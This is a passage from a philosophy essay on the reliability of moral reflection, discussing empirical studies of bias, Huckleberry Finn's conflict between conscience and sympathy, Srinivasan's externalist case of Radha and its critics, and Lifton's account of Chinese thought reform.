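In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect of the order in which the cases were presented. It also made no difference to how much people's judgments of a medical programme depended on whether they were told how many it would save or how many would die. Expertise in these questions didn't help either, and even philosophers who said they already had a stable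 opinion did no better.

The order of two cases can't affect what is right, so some of these judgments must have been mistaken. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) found slightly better results for ethicists, who were subject to some of the five well-known biases tested but did a little better than laypeople in some cases. All of these researchers used difficult or artificial cases, where small influences may matter more than they would in judgments about cruelty or theft. Stability also doesn't show that a judgment is correct, since Helen would give the same answer about wifely deference whatever order the cases came in.

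The best evidence that reflection can change a person's values comes from a study of university students. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other read one on giving to charity. Students could also watch a related video, and they then met for a 50-minute discussion. Later, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those in the charity group.

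The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed the same among the others. They also tried to measure choices with food vouchers, but too few students used them to show any effect. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), by the same researchers, again found that students bought less meat after a similar class.

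Many of these students must have grown up in families that ate meat, yet some came to disapprove of it and changed what they bought. That is hard to explain if reflection only confirms the values people start with. Their change in behavior contrasts with the results of a survey of professors that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014. About 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much less than the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

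Whether the students' values improved depends on whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Someone who thinks it isn't could read the same receipts as evidence that a persuasive article can mislead people. To tell whether the students were responding to good arguments, we would also need to know whether they would have resisted equally skilful bad ones. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the article, the video or the discussion had changed what the students ate.

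### Reflecting with other people

If the discussion was what mattered, that would support Ambardekar's main reply to Kornblith. Ambardekar is willing to grant that reflection often fails when people do it alone. But people also reflect together, when one says what she thinks, another disagrees, and they try to work out who has the better reasons. Experiments on people reflecting alone can't show that reflecting together fails too.

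He gives two reasons to expect it to work better. First, a person rarely disagrees with herself, and there is even something irrational about believing a thing while also believing she lacks good evidence for it. So if her first opinion is wrong, her later thoughts will probably agree with it, while other people have no need to. Second, other people are better than she is at finding faults in her arguments. The participants who rejected their own disguised arguments, for example, were better critics once they thought the arguments were someone else's.

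Ambardekar claims only that the evidence against solitary reflection leaves open whether reflecting with others is reliable overall. He admits that on politics, religion and morality, disagreement sometimes makes people more attached to their views. The evidence for this "backfire effect" has weakened. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected factual claims on 52 issues in experiments with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign of it. But a person can accept a factual correction and still keep the value that made the false claim attractive.

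Ambardekar's strongest experimental evidence also comes from questions with right answers, such as logic puzzles that groups solve better than individuals. On moral questions he relies more on history, including the long public debate that preceded Britain's abolition of slavery. That debate included opponents of slavery, whereas Helen's mother, her sisters and the women at her church may all have learned what a good wife is from the same people she did.

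## Huckleberry Finn: when conscience is wrong and sympathy is right

If everyone a person could consult was taught by the same people, the only objection to what they taught her may come from her own feelings. Philosophers have discussed one such case for fifty years. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a white boy of thirteen or fourteen runs away from his violent father and travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the free state of Illinois, Jim talks excitedly about his freedom, and Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He is shocked when Jim adds that he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will have someone steal the children if their owner refuses to sell. Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately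 feels "light as a feather".

As Huck sets off in a canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, so he says the man is white, and keeps them away by pretending the man is his father and has smallpox. Back on the raft, Huck is sure he has done wrong out of weakness, but he realises he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up. He sees no point in learning to do right if it is more trouble and feels no better, so he resolves to do whatever "come handiest at the time".

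In Frankfurt's terms, Huck resembles the unwilling addict. His sincere higher-order judgment favours slavery, so although he wants to protect Jim, he wants his desire to report him to prevail. When he protects Jim anyway, he regards it as a defeat.

### Principles and sympathies

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) uses the episode to examine conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he expects readers to agree about his examples. He uses "sympathy" to mean any feeling for another person, such as pity or a reluctance to cause harm. He distinguishes such feelings from judgments about what one ought to do, and he doesn't think they are always right. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor may long to hold the child close, but she should let the doctor examine the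 child.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of conscience. Huck thinks that Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve losing Jim, and that he knew Jim was running away and could have told somebody. He looks for an argument for protecting Jim and can't find one, and he doesn't even consider that friendship might give him a reason. If he had decided by weighing his reasons, he would have turned Jim in.

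Bennett uses Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the Nazi concentration camps, as an example of someone whose principles overrode his sympathy. In a speech to SS generals at Posen in 1943, Himmler praised them for having seen a thousand corpses lying together and remained "decent fellows". He wanted his men neither to become heartless nor to break down. When his physician protested at the suffering of the Jews, Himmler replied that greatness had to step over dead bodies and that this would be a great burden for him. Bennett believes Himmler did feel sympathy for his victims, acted against it on principle, and suffered nausea and stomach cramps as a result.

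Holton rejects this portrait in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. In the same speech, Himmler said that his men owed honesty and loyalty only to people of their own blood, and that it was a crime to worry about anyone else. He already had stomach pains in 1928, long before the murders. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for the people he persecuted, so he may have had no sympathy to overcome. But Himmler's concern about breakdowns suggests that some of his men felt horror, and they carried out the killings anyway.

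Bennett's third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist preacher and philosopher in New England. Edwards held that everyone deserves eternal torment, though God arbitrarily spares some people. He argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime. Since God is infinitely excellent, a crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment. Edwards added that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer without pity, because they will know that God doesn't pity the damned and that pity would be out of place. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life, though it is risky to infer a man's feelings from his sermons. A believer who did pity the damned would think the pity was wrong, so the feeling could never count against the doctrine.

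Huck thinks he must either obey his principles or give up on morality. Bennett thinks Huck could have revised his principles instead. Experience can produce feelings that make it impossible to keep believing a principle. The English poet Wilfred Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In one poem he describes a man choking to death in a gas attack and says that nobody who had seen it would tell children that it is sweet and right to die for one's country.

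Principles are useful too, because sympathy comes and goes. They can stop people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or self-absorbed. Bennett refuses to give his sympathies "a blank cheque". He thinks someone fighting for the Allies in the Second World War would have been right not to let its horrors turn him into a pacifist.

Owen and this Allied soldier might have felt the same horror, yet Bennett thinks that only Owen should have changed a principle because of it. He can say this because he already disapproves of uncritical patriotism and approves of the war against Hitler. He therefore doesn't offer a way to decide whether a feeling or a principle should yield. He accepts that he can't step outside his own morality to check it. He writes that nobody can coherently call the principles she now holds bad, but she can expect that some of them need improving and stay open to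 correction. Consulting her feelings helps because they may conflict with her principles.

### Would better reflection have helped Huck?

Stanovich also discusses Huck in *The Robot's Rebellion*. Blackmore reports in her review that Stanovich usually sides with reason against automatic responses, for example when someone tries to eat less fat and sugar. Huck's case is different because we want him to follow his gut response, which comes from empathy and friendship. Stanovich attributes the difference to how Huck acquired his principles. People adopt some memes without reflection, such as their childhood religion, and others only after evaluating them, such as a theory. Huck never examined the memes that make him feel guilty. Stanovich argues that people with greater analytic ability and better critical memes can rebel against such memes as well as their genes.

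This fits Huck well, but it doesn't work as a general test, because Himmler and Edwards had both thought about their principles and still held terrible ones. Himmler became a Nazi in his early twenties, so he didn't simply absorb the party's principles as a child, and he had an answer ready when his physician raised the obvious objection. Edwards defended eternal punishment with elaborate arguments, and Bennett considers some of his philosophy first-rate.

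Stanovich could reply that Himmler and Edwards reflected badly. Himmler's answer was little more than a metaphor about cleansing the soil, but Edwards reasoned carefully, and his conclusion follows from his premises. Readers who reject his premise that a crime is worse the more excellent its victim may at first have no better reason than their horror at his conclusion. If reflection counts as good only when it reaches conclusions that decent people accept, then good reflection would certainly have led to helping Jim, but Huck could not have used this test to find out what to do.

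*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke 2020) makes a more practical case for reflection. Clarke disputes Bennett's view that Huck couldn't conceive of any morality except the one he had learned. Huck knows what abolitionists are and that some states forbid slavery, and he has heard his father rage about a black man from Ohio who was allowed to vote. He even strongly disapproves of slave sales that separate families. Abolitionists worked in towns a short boat trip from his home, and he could have asked them for their reasons. Instead, he decides on the raft to stop thinking about right and wrong. Clarke argues that Huck had almost no chance of rejecting slavery without more thought, though he doesn't claim that more thought would certainly have been enough.

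An abolitionist could have questioned whether Miss Watson had any right to own Jim. Huck assumed that she did, so he could go over her complaint for hours without finding the mistake.

Huck also has some evidence of his own against what he was taught. He grew up believing that black people mind losing their families much less than white people do. When he overhears Jim mourning for his wife and children, he decides that Jim cares just as much, although "it don't seem natural". Later, Jim gives up his chance to escape so that Huck's friend Tom Sawyer, who has a bullet in his leg, can see a doctor. Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception to what Huck was taught. Clarke argues that this lets Huck justify freeing Jim while still believing that other black people are inferior.

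### Did Huck only have a lucky feeling?

Twain grew up in Missouri, a slave state, and wrote later that as a schoolboy he had no aversion to slavery. The local papers never criticised it, and the preachers said God approved of it. When he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at the slave's head. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, but it still seemed "somehow wrong", and he could not have explained why. Like Huck, he had a feeling that was right and no argument to support it. He might have been responding to something important, or the feeling might have been right by chance.

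Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that Huck was responding to Jim as a person. If he were merely too soft-hearted to see a man in chains, she says, he would be a racist boy who did something good by accident. In her interpretation, Huck keeps noticing on their journey that Jim resembles him. They speak the same way, know and don't know the same things, and share superstitions. Huck never thinks about what this means, but it gradually leads him to treat Jim as a person like himself. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would have thought absurd. Arpaly contrasts Huck, who responds to people more equally than his racist opinions would suggest, with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when they see someone of another race.

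On her account, people deserve moral praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't recognise those reasons as moral. Jim's being a person makes it wrong to hand him over, and it is also why Huck can't bring himself to do it. She contrasts Huck with Ron, an imaginary extremist who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. He does the right thing because he wants to do right, but her being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

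How much credit a person deserves also depends on how strong their concern is. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, sometimes felt compassion for victims of the regime and called it weakness of will. Arpaly imagines Goebbels being too tired one evening to resist it and letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if his reason were the same as Huck's, he would deserve little credit, because he usually overcame his compassion easily. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to make him act against everything he believes about his duty.

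Some philosophers still think an agent like Arpaly's Huck would be right only by luck. Sliwa (2016) holds that an action has moral worth only if the person knows it is right, and Huck thinks his is wrong. Zoë Johnson King argues that people do something by accident if they have no idea they are doing it. Holton answers her with an example from cycling. To turn left without skidding, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean to the left. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so they don't do it by accident.

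The cyclist example shows that people can respond correctly without knowing how they do it, but it doesn't show that Huck did so. Holton himself doubts that Huck was so unaware. When Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Twain also described the conflict as one between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In Holton's view, Huck already sensed that protecting Jim had something moral in its favour. That would explain why he expected his conscience to trouble him whichever choice he made. If so, he had the beginnings of a second moral judgment as well as a feeling, though he couldn't yet defend that judgment.

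Even if Arpaly is right that Huck deserves praise, it doesn't follow that he should trust his feelings. In a later paper subtitled *You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly says that moral worth depends on whether a motive matches what makes the action right, not on how reliably the motive leads to right actions. Huck could therefore deserve full credit for lying to the slave hunters even if his feelings misled him later.

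Clarke argues that they did mislead him. On the raft, Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children but shows no sympathy for the children. Later, when Jim is a prisoner on a farm, Huck helps Tom turn the rescue into a three-week game. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and hide a piece of a candlestick in his food. Jim damages his teeth biting on it, and Huck is delighted with how well it worked. Clarke thinks that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he may have felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This would explain the lie just as well as Arpaly's theory does.

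The chapters about the game are weak evidence, because many literary scholars read them as an allegory of how white Americans treated black Americans after the Civil War. Holton thinks Twain abandons any careful account of Huck's psychology there. But Huck's pity for the slave owner comes only a few pages before the lie. The society that taught him his principles had also influenced whom he felt sorry for.

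Arpaly doesn't recommend doing without principles either. People who mistake their virtues for vices are likely to try to make themselves worse. Some decisions, such as how to vote, are also hard to get right by feeling alone. She suggests that some people who voted for Hitler were morally average, but too unreflective to see through a candidate who promised them jobs and order.

### The same conflict with the sides reversed

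In the passage from Stanovich's later book quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, someone who has been dedicated to inclusion all her life recoils at the sight of a disfigured person. Suppose her name is Claire and the other person is Martin, a new colleague with a badly scarred face. Like Huck, she has a strong response that her principles condemn, and she wishes she didn't have it. But hardly anyone would advise her to trust it. Martin has done nothing to deserve it, and it will probably hurt him if he notices.

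Neither higher-order judgments nor immediate responses deserve trust as a rule. If people always followed their higher-order judgments, Claire would treat Martin well, but Huck would send Jim back to slavery. If they always followed their immediate responses, Huck would protect Jim, but Claire would avoid Martin. Friedman's suggestion that a principle may be the foreign part of a person fits Huck but not Claire. Huck's conscience is wrong about slavery, and its disapproval there may count in an action's favour, as with the worst standard in the numerical example. But it also supports honesty and gratitude.

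How Claire acquired her principle doesn't settle the matter either. Perhaps her parents told her when she was four that she must be kind to people who look different, and she never thought about it again. By Stanovich's distinction, she would have acquired it as unreflectively as Huck acquired his, but it would still be a good principle.

A more useful question is what each response depends on. Huck's concern for Jim grew as he got to know him. Claire's recoil began when she knew only what Martin looked like. If she works with him for a month, she may learn that he is funny, but she won't learn anything that justifies recoiling from him. Huck's principle also relies partly on beliefs about black people that Jim keeps contradicting, whereas nothing about Martin gives Claire a reason to doubt her principle.

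Her recoil may also fade as she gets used to his face, but that wouldn't show it was mistaken. Bennett is sure that many of Himmler's killers lost their sympathy for their victims, but they hadn't discovered anything that made pity inappropriate. To say this, we have to assume that the victims' suffering mattered and their ancestry didn't, which Himmler would have denied. So comparing a response with the facts still requires a standard for which facts matter.

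Huck could have made some progress without settling that question. Once he heard Jim mourning, he knew people had misled him about how much Jim cared for his family. He could then have asked whether they had also misled him about other enslaved people, but he never did.

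## Radha: when reflection confirms what everyone around her believes

Huck's feelings at least disagreed with his conscience. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, describes a woman whose feelings and conscience agree and are both wrong. Radha lives in rural India, and her husband, Krishnan, regularly beats her. Afterwards he often says he is sorry he had to do it, but that she brought it on herself by being disobedient or uncaring. Her parents, elders and friends think the same, and she has never heard anyone disagree. Radha has thought about the question thoroughly and concluded that men and women have natural roles, and that a wife who misbehaves deserves a beating.

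Nussbaum's Vasanti thought her husband's violence was bad, even though she expected no better. Radha finds the beatings humiliating, but they also make her feel guilty, and she blames only herself. She presumably wants the pain to stop, and thinks being a better wife would stop it. If she asks herself whether she ought to feel guilty, she answers yes. If she then wonders whether to trust that answer, everyone she respects tells her she should. The same false belief about men and women has shaped what people tell her, what she feels and how she reasons, so none of these can correct the others.

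### Justified or only excused

Srinivasan doesn't blame Radha for her belief. Radha is doing the best she can, and few people would do better in her place. But Srinivasan thinks this excuses the belief without justifying it. A driver who backs carefully out of his drive and kills a neighbour's dog has an excuse, but he wasn't justified in killing the dog. Radha's belief is likewise unjustified, in Srinivasan's view, because her society's beliefs have cut her off from the moral facts of her own situation.

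Not every theory of justification allows this verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains that internalists think two people who are the same internally are justified in believing the same things. Some internalists count only what a person can discover by introspection and reflection as internal, while others include her whole mental life. On both views, a belief is typically justified if it fits her evidence. Externalists think that justification also depends on how she is actually connected to the world, for instance on whether the way she formed the belief usually leads to true beliefs, even if she can't tell. Radha's belief fits all her evidence, so a typical internalist would call it justified, but an externalist can say it isn't, because her way of forming beliefs about wives leads her away from the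 truth.

### Nour and Charles

Srinivasan contrasts Radha with two people who can say less to justify their beliefs but are right. One is Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, who has dinner at a white friend's home. The friend's father is generous and asks her about herself, but she leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't think of anything he did to suggest it. He does consider Arabs fanatical and backward, and Nour unconsciously picked up subtle signs of this in his behaviour. She detects racism reliably but doesn't know she can.

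Charles comes from a working-class family and has just become a fellow of an Oxford college. One colleague is surprised that someone from a state school is so well-spoken, and others call him "Chavvy Charles", after a British insult for working-class people. He complains to the Master, the head of the college, who is also from a working-class family and whose judgment he trusts. The Master says it is harmless fun and that Charles's background has made him oversensitive. Charles, who is good at recognising class prejudice, doesn't change his mind. But he can't explain why the Master is wrong, because he has never heard of "false consciousness", the Marxist term for oppressed people's acceptance of ideas that help to keep them down.

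Srinivasan thinks Nour's and Charles's beliefs are justified and amount to knowledge. Her verdicts on Nour, Charles and Radha depend on how each is connected to the truth rather than on how things look to them.

### Three older cases

Srinivasan pairs each of her cases with an imaginary case of the kind philosophers often use to argue against externalism. Nour resembles Norman, BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, who has no reason to think he is one. Charles resembles Mary, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery and still believes it is red after an assistant tells her that a hidden red light makes everything there look red. The assistant's claim is part of an artists' hoax, but Mary does not know that. Radha resembles Jane, a brain in a vat, who has the experiences of a normal life and believes that she has hands.

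| Srinivasan's case | Her verdict | Older case | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nour believes a hunch she can't explain | Justified | Norman believes a hunch he can't explain | Not justified |
| Charles ignores the Master's misleading assurance | Justified | Mary ignores the assistant's misleading warning | Not justified |
| Radha believes what a misleading society supports | Not justified | Jane believes what misleading experiences support | Justified |

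If two paired cases are alike in everything that bears on justification, they should get the same verdict, so the intuition about one of them must be wrong. Srinivasan would rather reject the intuitions about the older cases. People have experience of racism, class prejudice and sexism but not of brains in vats, so she expects their judgments about her cases to be more reliable.

Srinivasan also explains why people judge the two sets differently. Her three characters live under what she calls bad ideology, widespread false beliefs that support a system of oppression and are supported by it. When people think about such conditions, they care less about whether someone has believed responsibly than about whether oppression has distorted her view. Srinivasan grants that this explanation is psychological and doesn't by itself prove externalism.

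### Are the cases really alike?

In *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shares all six intuitions but denies that the cases match. He imagines that Nour's host is not racist but has Asperger's syndrome, and that Nour senses this because her brother has it too. Her hunch still seems justified, though ideology plays no part in the case. Schwarz thinks the important difference is that people often respond to cues they can't name, whereas almost everything Norman knows about how people learn things counts against clairvoyance. But BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence either way, and when Schwarz manages to imagine such a person, Norman no longer seems unjustified to him.

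He uses Bayes' theorem to distinguish Charles from Mary. Suppose one in a thousand things that look red is really white under a red light, so Mary starts out 99.9% sure the sculpture is red. To add some invented figures, suppose an assistant would give this warning about half of the white sculptures that look red, but only about one in 10,000 red ones. After the warning, Mary's confidence should fall to about 17%. Charles is also 99.9% sure there is prejudice after what his colleagues have said. But the Master had already wrongly promised him that he would feel welcome. If the Master would offer his second assurance 95% of the time when there was no prejudice and 90% of the time when there was, Charles should remain about 99.9% sure.

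So Charles may be justified by internalist standards too. But this calculation takes his 99.9% for granted, which the Master questioned when he called Charles oversensitive. If Charles has no answer, perhaps he should have been less sure to begin with.

Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, a draft of a paper she published in 2022, argues that the details of Nour's and Charles's cases matter. People who have often faced prejudice usually have some idea that they are good at noticing it, even if they lack the theoretical vocabulary. If Nour and Charles do, internalists can explain why they are justified. If they don't, it is hard to see why they believe their hunches at all, and Johnson King doesn't find their beliefs well justified.

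Johnson King also describes Alice, a white woman who senses that Liam, a black colleague, speaks to her dismissively because she is a woman. Liam answers that people are always calling him aggressive because of a stereotype about black men, and he reminds Alice of times he was especially gracious to her. Suppose Alice is right about Liam but dismisses his answer because she is sure things must be as they seem to her. She is then in the same position as Charles, yet her belief seems poorly justified. Johnson King considers this case more realistic than Srinivasan's, since most people are privileged in some ways and disadvantaged in others. If realistic cases deserve more trust, as Srinivasan says, this one counts against Srinivasan's view.

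Radha's case is the most important one for deciding when to trust reflection, and both critics deny that she is like Jane. Johnson King points out that a normal woman with hands could have the same experiences as Jane. But no woman exactly like Radha could deserve the beatings, because two people can't differ in what they deserve unless something else about them differs too. Srinivasan had already considered this objection, using the example of an early chemist who accidentally contaminates a sample and so gets evidence that water is not H₂O. His evidence is misleading even though water could not have been anything else. Radha can likewise have misleading evidence for something that could not have been true.

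Another objection, from Schwarz, is that Jane seems to see her hands, which is evidence that they are there, while Radha has only heard people defend a view. He doesn't think that hearing a view defended is, in general, evidence for it. But people have to take much of what they know on trust, as the young Aleut does when he copies his father's kayak. The Aleut can see that his father's boats float, while Radha's elders have no comparable record of being right about who deserves a beating. But Radha also feels guilty after a beating, and when someone feels guilty, it usually seems to her that she has done wrong.

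### Could Radha have worked it out?

An internalist could also accept that Radha is unjustified and say that she hasn't reflected properly. On this view, which Srinivasan calls strong rationalism, anyone with ordinary mental abilities can discover by thought alone that wives don't deserve beatings. Srinivasan finds this implausible. Radha understands the question and has thought about it as carefully as she can, and Srinivasan believes quite a few real women are like her.

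Smithies, in *The Problem of Morally Repugnant Beliefs*, defends the related view that nobody can be justified in holding a false belief about her own moral obligations. We can apply his argument to Krishnan, who says he had to beat Radha. If Krishnan were justified in believing that he ought to beat her, he would be justified in doing it and would need no excuse. But he surely does need one. Smithies concludes that everyone has justification to believe certain moral truths, such as that genocide is always wrong, without needing any particular experience.

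This argument fits Krishnan's belief about what he ought to do better than Radha's belief about what she deserves, though she probably also believes that she ought to obey him. It also helps her very little, because she may never be able to find the justification it gives her. Smithies's idealised reflection had the same problem in Helen's case.

### Credit for trying

Johnson King allows that Radha's belief may be "fairly well-justified". Johnson King thinks people earn justification, to varying degrees, by looking for gaps and distortions in their evidence. If Radha has honestly examined her beliefs and returned to them each time, she deserves credit for the effort. Calling her belief unjustified merely because ideology influenced it would treat her as if she played no part in forming it. Johnson King also wants to distinguish conscientious people whom ideology misleads from internet trolls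 who don't care what is true.

She admits that her view has an uncomfortable result. If years of oppression had left Radha with too little confidence to examine her beliefs, she would be less justified in holding them, though hardly more to blame.

Both sides may be right about Radha. Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, argues that "justified", like "likely", has several legitimate meanings. Suppose a coin is biased, but nobody knows which way. One person says heads is as likely as tails, meaning that she is equally confident of each. Another denies it, meaning that the coin itself favours one side. They don't really disagree, and people who argue about whether Radha is justified may not either. Bradley (2025), in *Context-sensitive epistemic justification*, similarly argues that much of the dispute disappears if the meaning of "justified"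 depends on context.

Pettigrew also disputes Srinivasan's claim that externalism is better suited to explaining how society affects what people know. If Charles later learned about false consciousness, an internalist could say that he now has a good answer to the Master, and that he has it because he lives in a society where people developed the idea and he had the time and freedom to read about it.

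Distinguishing several meanings of "justified" doesn't make Radha's reflection more reliable. She may deserve credit for thinking hard, but other people can't take her conclusion as evidence that she deserves the beatings, because she would have reached it whether or not she deserved them.

### Do we only know that she is wrong?

Srinivasan tells the reader that Radha is mistaken and that Nour and Charles are not. Readers may therefore be mistaking their reaction to who is right for a judgment about who is justified. John Turri argues in *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology* that truth has a "profound effect" on how people evaluate beliefs, even when the evidence is the same. Weissglass (2021) replies to Turri in *Is belief evaluation truth sensitive?*

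Srinivasan considers a narrower worry, that readers' politics might influence their verdicts. She thinks abortion is permissible, so she imagines a world in which it is wrong. Thomas grows up there among people who all defend it and tell him that his doubts come from hatred of women. He is sensitive to the moral truth, so he continues to believe that abortion is wrong. Srinivasan feels strongly that he is justified, although this goes against her politics. That is some evidence against political bias, at least in her own case, but it doesn't separate justification from truth, because Thomas is also right in the story.

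In another variation, Radha wrongly believes that she deserves the last slice of cake. Her friends and family all say so, and she agrees after careful thought. Srinivasan suspects that internalists would be more willing to call this belief justified, and she takes this to support her explanation in terms of ideology. But a mistake about cake is much less serious than one about violence, so people may refuse to call Radha's original belief justified because they don't want to seem to excuse the beatings.

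Truth can't explain every verdict, though. Many readers will still think that Alice should have listened to Liam, even though she is right about him. Srinivasan might accept that truth affects the verdicts, since she says in a footnote that she thinks only true beliefs can be justified. But on that view, Radha's belief is unjustified simply because it is false, and we don't need to know anything about her society to say so. Ideology would still explain why she made the mistake and why reflection didn't correct it.

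Suppose Radha's elders also taught her to look after sick neighbours, and she accepted this just as she accepted what they said about wives. Most people would call her belief about neighbours justified. An externalist can agree if trusting one's elders about kindness counts as a different method from trusting them about marriage. But a method can be described in many ways, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem, and it is tempting to choose the description after deciding which belief is true.

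The connection to truth that externalists require may also fail to expose the effects of oppression. Srinivasan imagines a man whose treatment of his wife makes her submissive, and who therefore reliably and correctly believes that she is. Srinivasan is inclined to call his belief justified. Helen's husband might know in this way that Helen will defer to him, but it wouldn't follow that she should.

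### What a theorist can see and Radha can't

If externalism is right, people can reflect as well as anyone could and still lack justification, with no sign that anything is wrong. *The Fragile Estate*, Srinivasan's 2013 doctoral thesis, argues that even our knowledge of whether we are violating the norms of belief depends on forces outside our control. So a reader who wonders whether she is more like Nour or Radha can't find out by introspection. Both women are sure of what they believe, and Radha would seem to have the stronger case because she can give reasons and everyone agrees with her, while Nour can only say that she "just knows". Disagreeing with everyone isn't a reliable sign of insight either. Charles is right to dismiss the Master, but a colleague who wrongly suspects a plot against him could dismiss the Master just as firmly.

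Externalism is still useful to someone who can study Radha's situation from outside. It explains how she can be badly wrong without being careless or stupid, and why telling her to think harder would do little good. Pettigrew makes a similar distinction between ways of misleading people. In one of his examples, the police test the DNA of all 100,000 people in a town, using a test that wrongly matches 1% of innocent people, and put someone who matches on trial. About 1,000 innocent people would match too, so a match alone makes guilt only about 0.1% likely, but the prosecutor hopes the jurors will think it is 99% likely. The jurors can protect themselves by reasoning better. But gaslighting, which makes people doubt what they have rightly noticed, usually works on those who respond reasonably to misleading evidence. They need better evidence, and so does Radha, even if nobody around her is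 deliberately deceiving her.

Radha can't use the theory in the same way. If someone told her to trust only convictions she had formed reliably, she would consult her elders and her conscience and decide that this was one of them. Johnson King therefore objects that people can't use a test to decide what to do if they can't apply it to themselves. She proposes instead that they work out in what ways they belong to a dominant group and in what ways to a marginalised one. They should then be humble about subjects on which their dominant position may mislead them, and bold about those on which their marginalised position helps them see clearly.

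This advice would encourage Nour to trust her hunch. Radha would find it harder to use, because she thinks wives naturally rank below their husbands and sees no reason to suspect that people ignore what wives know. Johnson King replies that everyone grows up seeing how power can distort people's views. Radha may remember a strong cousin who hit a weaker one and then persuaded the family that the weaker boy had started it. She could ask whether Krishnan does the same to her, but first something would have to make her connect the two.

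Srinivasan thinks women like Radha would usually need political engagement with others, not just more careful reflection. Even meeting someone who disagreed might not be enough. If a visiting nurse told Radha that no wife deserves a beating, Radha would have to weigh this new opinion against the word of everyone she loves, and she might decide that the nurse didn't understand marriage.

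## How reflection hardens harmful commitments

If Radha thinks over what the nurse told her and still believes, as firmly as before, that a disobedient wife deserves a beating, her reflection has failed to correct her. If she becomes surer of it, reflection has left her worse off. This second result is entrenchment, in which a person comes out of reflection holding a harmful commitment more firmly than before.

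We can measure how firmly Radha holds a belief by how much evidence it would take to change her mind. Suppose she was 60% sure before the nurse came and is 90% sure after thinking it over. Her odds have gone from 1.5 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the next visitor will need evidence six times as strong to bring her down to 50%. For a commitment that isn't a belief, such as a vocation, a better measure is how much she would sacrifice to keep it.

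Entrenchment differs from hypocrisy. An ethicist who condemns eating meat and then has a steak doesn't live by her judgment, whereas an entrenched person means what she says and often makes sacrifices for it. Entrenchment also differs from making excuses in bad faith. A cigarette manufacturer may tell a committee that smoking is harmless while warning his own children against it. He has thought only about what to say, and he would drop the claim if nobody were listening. But people can come to believe their own excuses, like the participants in Strandberg's experiment whose opinions shifted after they defended answers they had never given.

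Fear or money can also harden a commitment, while reflection contributes little. We can compare these explanations in historical cases.

### Doubt as a symptom

After the Communists took power in China in 1949, they tried to remake people's beliefs through a programme called thought reform. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through it, 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese, in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He describes them in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961).

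One of them, whom Lifton calls George Chen, had studied physics at Peking University. During one campaign, students had to confess the wrongs of their families. George at first thought it would be immoral to denounce his own family. Then he watched his classmates happily criticise theirs and concluded that his reluctance "must be due to my own selfishness". He told the class that his father, a former official of the defeated Nationalist government, was a reactionary who had worked against the people.

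Reflection hardened George's loyalty to the Party. He judged himself by the "people's standpoint", which treated any attachment that conflicted with the Party's aims as selfish. He could have taken his love for his father as a reason to doubt the campaign, but by this standard it was another fault to correct. He judged himself the same way when the government falsely claimed that American planes had dropped germs on China. George believed the charge but kept picturing Americans as cheerful and innocent, and he was ashamed that he couldn't hate them as much as his classmates did. Another student, Mr. Hu, went to the school doctor because he was always tired. The doctor found nothing physically wrong and told him that his thoughts must be sick.

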